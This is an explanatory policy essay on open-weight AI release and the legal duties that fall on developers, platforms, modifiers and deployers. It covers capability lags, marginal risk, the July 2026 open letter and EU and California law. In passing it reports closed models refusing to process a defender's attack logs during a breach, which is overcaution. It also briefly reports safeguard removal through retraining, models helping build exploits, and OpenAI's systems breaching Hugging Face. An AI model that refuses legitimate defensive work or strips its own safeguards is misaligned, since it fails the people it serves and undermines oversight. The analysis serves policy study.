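# Enforceable Oversight of Open-Weight AI: Legal Duties and Public-Private Coordination

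## What open-weight models are and who handles them after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Someone who has the weights and a large enough computer can run the model without further help from the company that made it. The best-known commercial systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, are closed. Their weights stay on machines the company controls, and customers send requests and get back answers.

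People often call open-weight models "open-source", usually incorrectly. An open-source model comes with the freedom to use, study, change and share it, and with enough information about its data and code to exercise those freedoms. Most big releases leave out the training data and the full training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the label therefore overstates how transparent these models are. It also argues that the weights matter more for governance than the other components, because people need them to repurpose a model.

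### From hosted access to full weights

Developers can choose among several levels of access to a model. A company can keep the model to itself or offer it through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send requests to the company's machines. It can also let only approved researchers download the weights, publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, or publish them with almost no conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses similar categories in its data on model capabilities. It lists Google's Gemma 4 as "restricted use" and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as "unrestricted", though anyone can download either.

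A developer can also move a single model along this range through a staged release, widening access step by step. In 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

### The path of one model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient model to follow. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the "3T class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. Moonshot is the developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides whether to release its weights. Until release, the developer knows more about the model than anyone else, because it knows what went into the training data, has the test results, and chooses the safeguards (training or filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests).

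Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Until the weights came out, people could use the model only through a service that Moonshot controlled. The company could have studied the logs, blocked an account, tightened a filter or called off the release. It released the weights on 4 November, the date from which Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the model's lag behind its closed rivals. Anyone who downloaded them could then run the model outside Moonshot's controls.

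Weights usually reach the public through a hosting platform, a site or registry such as Hugging Face or Ollama. The platform can see which account uploaded a file, the accompanying description and how often people download it, but it cannot see the model running on somebody else's computer. It can refuse an upload, require people to fill in an application form before downloading, or delete the page.

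Modifiers train a released model further, merge it with another or edit its weights to produce a derivative. Their aims are mostly ordinary. A law firm may want a model that drafts in its house style, and a university may want one that works better in a language the developer neglected. A modifier controls how the derivative behaves and need not tell anyone that it exists. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, and a well-meaning modifier can weaken them by accident. If a modifier uploads the derivative, it becomes available to thousands of people who could not have made it themselves.

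At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Another group, redistributors, therefore converts existing models into formats that are easier to use, for instance by storing each number with fewer bits, and publishes the copies without intending to change how the model behaves. Redistributors know little about who uses their copies, but they decide which version to copy and whether to include the original licence and documentation.

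Even a shrunken copy of a very large model may need more hardware than a business wants to buy, so many businesses use a cloud operator, a company that rents out computing power or runs models for customers on its own machines. If the operator runs the model, customers' requests pass through its systems, so it can log or filter them and close accounts. An operator that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but normally not much about what they are running. Epoch AI's data include results for Chinese open-weight models that it accessed through Fireworks and Together, two American companies that had no part in training them.

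The last actor is the deployer, a person or organisation that uses the model in a product, service or workplace. The deployer picks the version, writes the standing instructions, adds any filters it thinks necessary and sees what its own users do. Someone who runs a model at home on their own hardware is both deployer and user, and nobody else sees how they use it.

These roles overlap. Moonshot was both developer and cloud operator when it sold access to its own model. But holding one role does not let a company see what happens in the others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that evaluates advanced models, used two Chinese open-weight models in network intrusion exercises for a study it published in July 2026. According to a note in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute did not use the developers' own services, so their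 logs would have contained no record of the exercises.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot reverse the release. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and each copy works as well as the original and runs without contacting the developer. Even if a court ordered Moonshot and every hosting platform to delete their copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model would still work on every machine that had already downloaded it.

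Repairs run into the same difficulty. When the developer of a closed model finds a fault, it changes the model on its own machines and its customers get the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that such updates work only if people downstream choose to adopt them. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, which has a stake in the subject because it releases open-weight models itself.) Many people have reasons not to update. A modifier who spent weeks training a derivative on the old version would have to repeat that training on the new one. A deployer whose product works may not want to disturb it, and a person who finds the fault useful will keep the old version.

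When many products are built on a few base models, an unrepaired flaw in one of those models can appear at once in every product that uses it. Tse and colleagues list biases and security weaknesses among the flaws that spread this way.

Researchers have tried to help developers regain some ability to track their models after release. One approach embeds a fingerprint in the weights so that an investigator can match a derivative to its parent model. Another marks the text or images the model produces. A determined person can defeat both, and Tse and colleagues claim only that such marks make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution afterwards.

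### What openness is good for

Some people want this permanence. A company that builds on a closed model can find that the developer has altered or retired it, whereas a downloaded model stays as it was. AISI counts this dependability among the benefits of open weights.

Privacy is another reason to use open-weight models. A hospital or bank can run one on its own premises without sending patient records or account details to the developer. The model also works without an internet connection.

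Open weights help researchers study how a model arrives at its output. This work, called interpretability research, often requires the model's parameters, which an API does not expose. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for part of its work. Researchers who have the weights but not the training data and code can examine the finished model but cannot repeat the process that made it.

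Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's claims about its model. They can look for bias, rerun the published tests, and attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would have. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, did not need permission from the Chinese company Z.AI to assess its GLM-5.2 model. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, but still well short of the strongest closed American models.

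Competition also pushes prices down, because many firms can sell access to the same open-weight model. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference is smaller at the top of the range. Willison found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

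The economic value of open-weight models is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of these models and used related figures instead, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. That figure is suggestive at best, because people can fully inspect and rebuild open-source software, which they can't do with a file of weights.

The security benefit of open-weight models is disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it in 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defences which work against a single attack will also work against millions of others. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics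 in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If downloadable models were years behind, their permanence would worry few people. They are months behind.

The most careful estimate for cyberattack skills is AISI's from July 2026, which put the lag at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, the easiest of which a technically minded novice could solve and the hardest of which call for a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them involves 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives this second result less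 weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also says that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little smaller. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Later results have changed the estimate little. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's model, whose weights had been released a month earlier, was comparable to a closed model from June. AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held".

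Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by less on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how long ago a closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days when the weights came out and 93 days by 3 December. For Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, it was 177 days.

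| Measure | Date of estimate | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months (best open model) |

These figures could understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models toward them. Every comparison here also uses closed models that the public can buy. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

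Open models that are only months behind closed ones can also be much less capable. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Closed models had improved by an unusually large amount that April, and open models had not yet done the same. By the end of the year Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with the closed models of June.

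Another Epoch AI experiment, from October 2026, shows what a lag of a few months means in practice. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. For cyber skills, the lag is now around half a year, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

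### When a duty is enforceable

Any rule about open-weight models has to fall on one of the actors in this chain, and they differ greatly in what they know and what they can do. A duty is enforceable when it meets five conditions:

1. The duty has an identifiable holder. An anonymous account that uploads a derivative is a poor candidate.
2. The holder is within a regulator's reach, for example because it has an office, assets or customers in the country.
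3. The holder is able to comply. An order to recall published weights fails on this point, however willing the developer.
4. Someone can detect a breach without relying on luck or a confession.
5. A sanction changes what happens. If a penalty leaves the harmful conduct as easy and attractive as before, it changes nothing.

The European Union's AI Act provides an example that meets them. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whom it calls providers, to evaluate those models for serious risks, even if they publish the weights. A company in Paris that trains such a model is easy to identify, is inside the EU, and has both the model and the staff to test it. The European Commission can demand the test records to check that they exist, and it can fine the company, whose managers know this while they are still deciding whether to release the model. According to *International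 AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI, the Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, so there is little practice yet by which to judge them.

The ban on military use in the licence for Meta's open-weight models is an example of a duty that fails. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models served Chinese military purposes despite the ban. The users could have complied by choosing another model. But Meta could not monitor how they used their copies, an American court would have had trouble enforcing the licence against them, and cancelling the licence would have left a working model on their machines.

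## The arguments for and against binding rules

The decision to publish a model's weights still rests mainly with the developer. The case for putting that decision under law has four premises:

1. Harm from a bad release falls mostly on people outside the company.
2. A careful developer can lose ground to a careless one.
3. Voluntary testing is uneven.
4. Nobody can undo a release.

If all four premises hold, governments have a reason to set a minimum standard that every developer must meet before release, but some of the premises are better supported than others.

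### Harm to outsiders and pressure from rivals

A hospital that loses its records to ransomware had no say in the developer's decision to publish the model that wrote the attack code. The developer may be embarrassed, but it doesn't pay to restore the hospital's systems. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, explains why open weights could make such attacks more common. Criminals who use a closed model have to send their methods and targets through a company's servers, where defenders may spot them or later reconstruct what happened. Saxe thinks this risk kept many attackers from using the best AI agents until the release of GLM-5.2, which they can run privately.

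There is less evidence of actual damage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government in which researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents. This is a single case, and it doesn't show whether the attackers would have done as well with other tools.

Outsiders also get many of the benefits of a release. A clinic that downloads a free model, for example, pays the developer nothing. A lawmaker therefore has to ask whether the model in question does more harm to outsiders than good.

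OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a good example of the worry about careless rivals. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the model, its first open-weight release since 2019, to do more safety testing. Within weeks of the eventual release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability. Özcan and colleagues describe the general problem that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish and another can publish its equivalent after minimal evaluation. However, the episode doesn't show that OpenAI lost any customers because of the delay.

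In a more recent example of restraint, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August 2026 while it finished security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. An analyst told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. No law required the delay. But waiting two weeks is a small sacrifice, and it is weak evidence of what a company would do if its test results gave it reason never to release the model.

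A law in one country would not remove the competitive pressure, because developers there would pay for the tests and their foreign rivals would not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of mandatory testing, concedes in a statement published by the company that testing would have to be global to be effective.

### Does the gpt-oss comparison still hold?

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives evidence of uneven testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks, measured the result, and concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba presented no comparable evaluations with their releases. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the two companies may have run private tests and found nothing alarming, but outsiders had no way to check.

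Özcan and colleagues also found safety gaps at American and European developers, not only Chinese ones. Meta had published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The French developer Mistral had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further capability testing.

By late 2026 the comparison is only partly accurate. When Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June, it reported no results of its own on cyber benchmarks, according to CAISI. Two months later it published such results for GLM-5.3, including a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security vulnerabilities. That score was higher than those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the risk framework that Z.AI helped write in November, Tse and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models should set a lower capability threshold for concern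 than developers of closed models do, because no later control will catch what the tests miss.

So the comparison no longer applies to every Chinese developer, but it still applies to voluntary testing. The same company published nothing about cyber risk in June and a good deal in August, and it was free to do either. Benchmark scores also measure less than OpenAI's test did, because they show what a model can do as released but not what it can do after someone modifies it for malicious use.

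Safeguards vary, as tests do. The Decoder reported that when the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Government tests can also come too late to affect a release. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July.

Almost nobody disputes that releasing a model's weights is permanent. That is a good reason to prefer rules that apply before publication over penalties that come later. But it doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous, since publishing a chemistry textbook is also permanent.

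### How much risk a release adds

The main objection to binding rules is based on marginal risk, which is how much worse off the world would be with an open-weight model than if the developer had kept the weights private. This is a different question from whether someone could misuse the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument in its current form. The paper is by researchers at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, including some at companies with an interest in openness, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

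Suppose that 5 in every 100 would-be attackers can already carry out some attack with search engines and closed models, and that 6 in 100 could do it if a new open model came out. The new model's marginal risk is the one additional attacker per 100. A study that counts all six includes harm that would have happened without the model.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not made this comparison clearly. They concluded that the research was too weak to establish how much risk open models add, and they called for better studies. People often misquote the paper as having shown that open models add little risk.

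Kapoor and colleagues did judge the marginal risk to be low in a few cases, including the use of models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, which the models of early 2024 could not do. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, so the new results count against their example but not their method.

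One difficulty with the method is that equal ability need not mean equal risk. If a closed model and an open one can write the same attack code, comparing test scores puts the open model's marginal risk at zero. But the closed model's owner can screen requests and shut down accounts, as Anthropic does, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A fair comparison would be between the open model with its safeguards removed and the closed model with its monitoring switched on.

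The other difficulty is that small increases in risk accumulate. If 5 attackers in 100 succeed at first and each of ten releases lets one more succeed, the total rises to 15, yet each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives the same warning, though not this example. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. OpenAI could reasonably say that its model added little risk, partly because other companies had already published nearly as capable models.

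Some facts also lower the estimate. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the added danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Those attackers have other options. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. Roughly the same was true in 2024, when the models were far less capable.

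### Concentrated power and lost defences

Even if open-weight models add some risk, restricting them might do more harm than the models themselves. If only a few companies are allowed to offer advanced AI, those companies set its price and decide what it will and won't do. Kapoor and colleagues compare this control to the power social media platforms have over public speech. With open weights, downstream developers can change the original company's choices if they disagree with them.

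Some people who do not oppose regulation share this worry. Elizabeth Seger was the lead author of an early analysis warning that malicious users could disable the safeguards of open models (Seger, 2023). Now at the Tony Blair Institute, she told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

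The objection that binding rules burden small developers is stronger for some rules than for others. Requiring every developer to hold a licence would seriously burden a university laboratory. A testing duty that applied only to the most capable models would fall on companies that can already afford enormous training runs. But training gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller developers each year unless somebody kept raising it.

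Defenders may also lose tools under binding rules. The usual example is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. The company turned to an open-weight model because closed American models refused to process the attack logs. Those models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

The incident is good evidence that a closed model can refuse to help a defender during an attack, but it is weaker evidence against regulation. Closed developers could give verified security teams a version that doesn't refuse, and Anthropic already offers limited access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. That only helps teams that signed up before an attack, which a small hospital probably hasn't done. But a duty to test a model before release would deprive defenders of it only if a bad result blocked its release.

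Whether wide access favours defence may also depend on the field. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days. But Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a biological virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

### Controls on copying

Restrictions might also fail because people get round them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, people will obtain AI in ways that are harder to see. Gomes expects some to use unapproved tools and others to come to depend on foreign cloud services or turn to suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

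Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is especially concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. A country without these chips can't train its own large model, but it can download a small one and adapt it to local needs. A US or EU restriction could remove that option.

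The evidence that restrictions displace activity is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but neither example involves model weights. The smuggling case also shows only that some chips got through, not how many would have reached the same buyers without controls. Still, files are much easier to smuggle than chips, so controls on downloads would probably not work better than controls on chips.

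Gomes also argues that restricting weights does not stop people from removing a closed model's safeguards through its developer's own retraining service. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. However, that model is old, and OpenAI could at least have monitored the account they used.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* still supports regulation. Gomes proposes chips that can verify what software they are running, liability for those who deploy modified models, and an international body with functions like those of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. That is more regulation than most supporters of pre-release testing ask for. The objection applies mainly to rules that try to stop people from downloading a model that is already public. It applies less to duties on developers before release, which don't depend on controlling copies.

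The US Constitution may also limit binding rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

### The open letter of July 2026

Both sides made these arguments publicly in the last week of July 2026. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared a three-page letter to policymakers in his first post on X. The first published version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral.

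Accounts differ on who organised it. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) credits Nvidia, while *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says Microsoft shepherded it. Fortune (2026) named both companies as leaders of the coalition, and Microsoft has kept the official list of signatories.

| Date | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia |
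| 28 July | 77, now including OpenAI and Google | ComplexDiscovery |
| 2 August | 235, now including Amazon | Willison |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Microsoft |

The final list, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not include Anthropic.

The letter's case is mostly economic. It argues that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models, keep prices down and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. On security, it argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed systems concentrates the risk of failure. It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It asks policymakers to fund computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions". It does not mention China, the source of most of the models that had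 alarmed Washington.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would target the wrong people, because those likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures: tighter controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter's economic case but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said that tests should settle the matter.

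Critics found self-interest on both sides, with some justification. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to a model that nobody else has. The rest of Masnick's title accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He considers distillation an ordinary form of learning, and finds complaints about it hypocritical from companies that trained on whatever text they could get. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accuses all sides of keeping the debate shallow to avoid exposing complications that don't suit them.

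Others thought the letter asked for too little openness. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay argues that science and society need fully open-source models. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) calls for the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own, so that China doesn't supply the whole ecosystem.

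David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, attacked Amodei's testing proposal, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Commercial motives explain who signed the letter, but they don't determine whether an argument is sound. The letter's claim about defenders and Amodei's doubts about it are both factual, and neither document includes a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

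### From the NTIA report to the 2026 executive order

The US government had examined the same question two years earlier. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its findings in July 2024. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the NTIA recommended monitoring the evidence rather than restricting open weights immediately.

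That reading of the evidence is now out of date, though it was reasonable in 2024. President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, and the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has since narrowed to months.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a voluntary programme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-approval. Wallstreetcn relayed an August Reuters report in which two people said officials had told leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models. If so, the government is still following the NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights but has dropped much of the monitoring meant to accompany it.

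### Where the two sides agree

The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. The letter acknowledges that release is irreversible, and Anthropic opposes a ban. Both sides want narrow legal measures against unlawful distillation. The letter favors rigorous evaluation, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei accepts that tests should exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. OpenAI signed the letter but has reportedly urged the Trump administration to make security tests mandatory for new models, according to Calcalist.

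The remaining disagreement is about when a government may stop a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), an open-weights supporter who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, proposes giving each actor duties over what it controls, so that developers test their models and distributors vouch for the files they host. He would let a government block publication only if it had clear evidence both that release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that a block would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but he thought one eventually would.

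An experiment could address his first point. Researchers would give the same dangerous task to comparable groups of people, one with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, one with a monitored closed model, and one with only a search engine. A large advantage for the first group should worry the letter's signatories. If that group did no better than the others, even with the strongest open models, supporters of strict rules would have a much weaker case. They should also reconsider if developers found safeguards that survived determined retraining, or if a national rule only moved releases abroad.

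Records of real attacks would help, but they will always be incomplete because so much use of downloaded weights goes unobserved. If few attacks are linked to open-weight models in a given year, that could mean the models are doing little harm, or that nobody can tell which attacks involved them. This makes the case for compulsory testing stronger than the case for compulsory restriction. A duty to test and publish the results would produce evidence that both sides lack, and the public would lose little if the models turned out to be safe.

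## Duties on developers before release

Before a model's weights are public, the developer controls every copy. It can retrain the model, postpone the release or keep the model behind an API, and a regulator with the right powers can require any of these measures. After release, a regulator can still fine the developer, but nobody can get the weights back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* concludes that this makes every step before release more important.

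Developers have to take some of those steps well before release. A developer that doesn't want its model to learn how to attack computer networks has to remove material on that subject from the training data before training starts. If it wants outsiders to test the model, it has to schedule time for that before release.

The main laws in Europe and the United States use only part of this opportunity. They require large developers to assess risks, keep records and publish reports, but none requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights.

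### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has imposed four basic duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

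Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, as the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains. The policy must respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and the summary must be reasonably detailed.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for this exemption. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or add conditions for users above a certain size. GLM-5.3's licence probably doesn't qualify. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release,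 companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service.

The exemption disappears completely for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that a very capable model could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will reach it, and may argue that its model is an exception. Article 55 then requires the provider to:

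- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

A count of operations is easy to check but measures danger poorly. A common rule of thumb estimates the count by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and by the number of tokens in the training data. Many of the largest models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model because of the model's abilities or reach, but somebody has to bring it to the Commission's attention,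 and by then the weights may be public.

### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

The EU AI Act's duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts write a more detailed Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and others have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, but Meta, then the best-known Western developer of open-weight models, refused.

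The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework that describes which risks they will accept. By the time each new model goes on the market, they also send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Their tests have to draw out the model's abilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would. For an open-weight model, that ought to include retraining it, because an attacker will have the weights. The code also requires signatories to guard the weights against theft until they publish them.

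Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The code doesn't settle this question.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a provider with a turnover below €500 million, which could bankrupt a small developer, and €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion.

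The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This works well for a closed model, which the provider can switch off, but not for weights that other people have already downloaded.

The office's best chance to affect an open release is before publication, although it has no power to approve models in advance. The two-week notice helps because a company often knows during training that it will pass 10^25 operations, so the office may hear of a model months before the public does and can start asking questions. Whether it does so will depend on its staff and its willingness to confront companies, which can't be judged from the text of the Act.

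### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, higher than the EU's, and counts later rounds of training toward it. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

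The law treats publishing weights as a form of deployment, because it defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model. A large developer must therefore publish a report by the time it releases the weights, summarizing its risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played. A developer below the revenue threshold must also publish a report, but it can leave out the risk assessment. This is a serious gap for open weights, because a company with little revenue can publish a very capable model, and the model's reach won't depend on the company's revenue.

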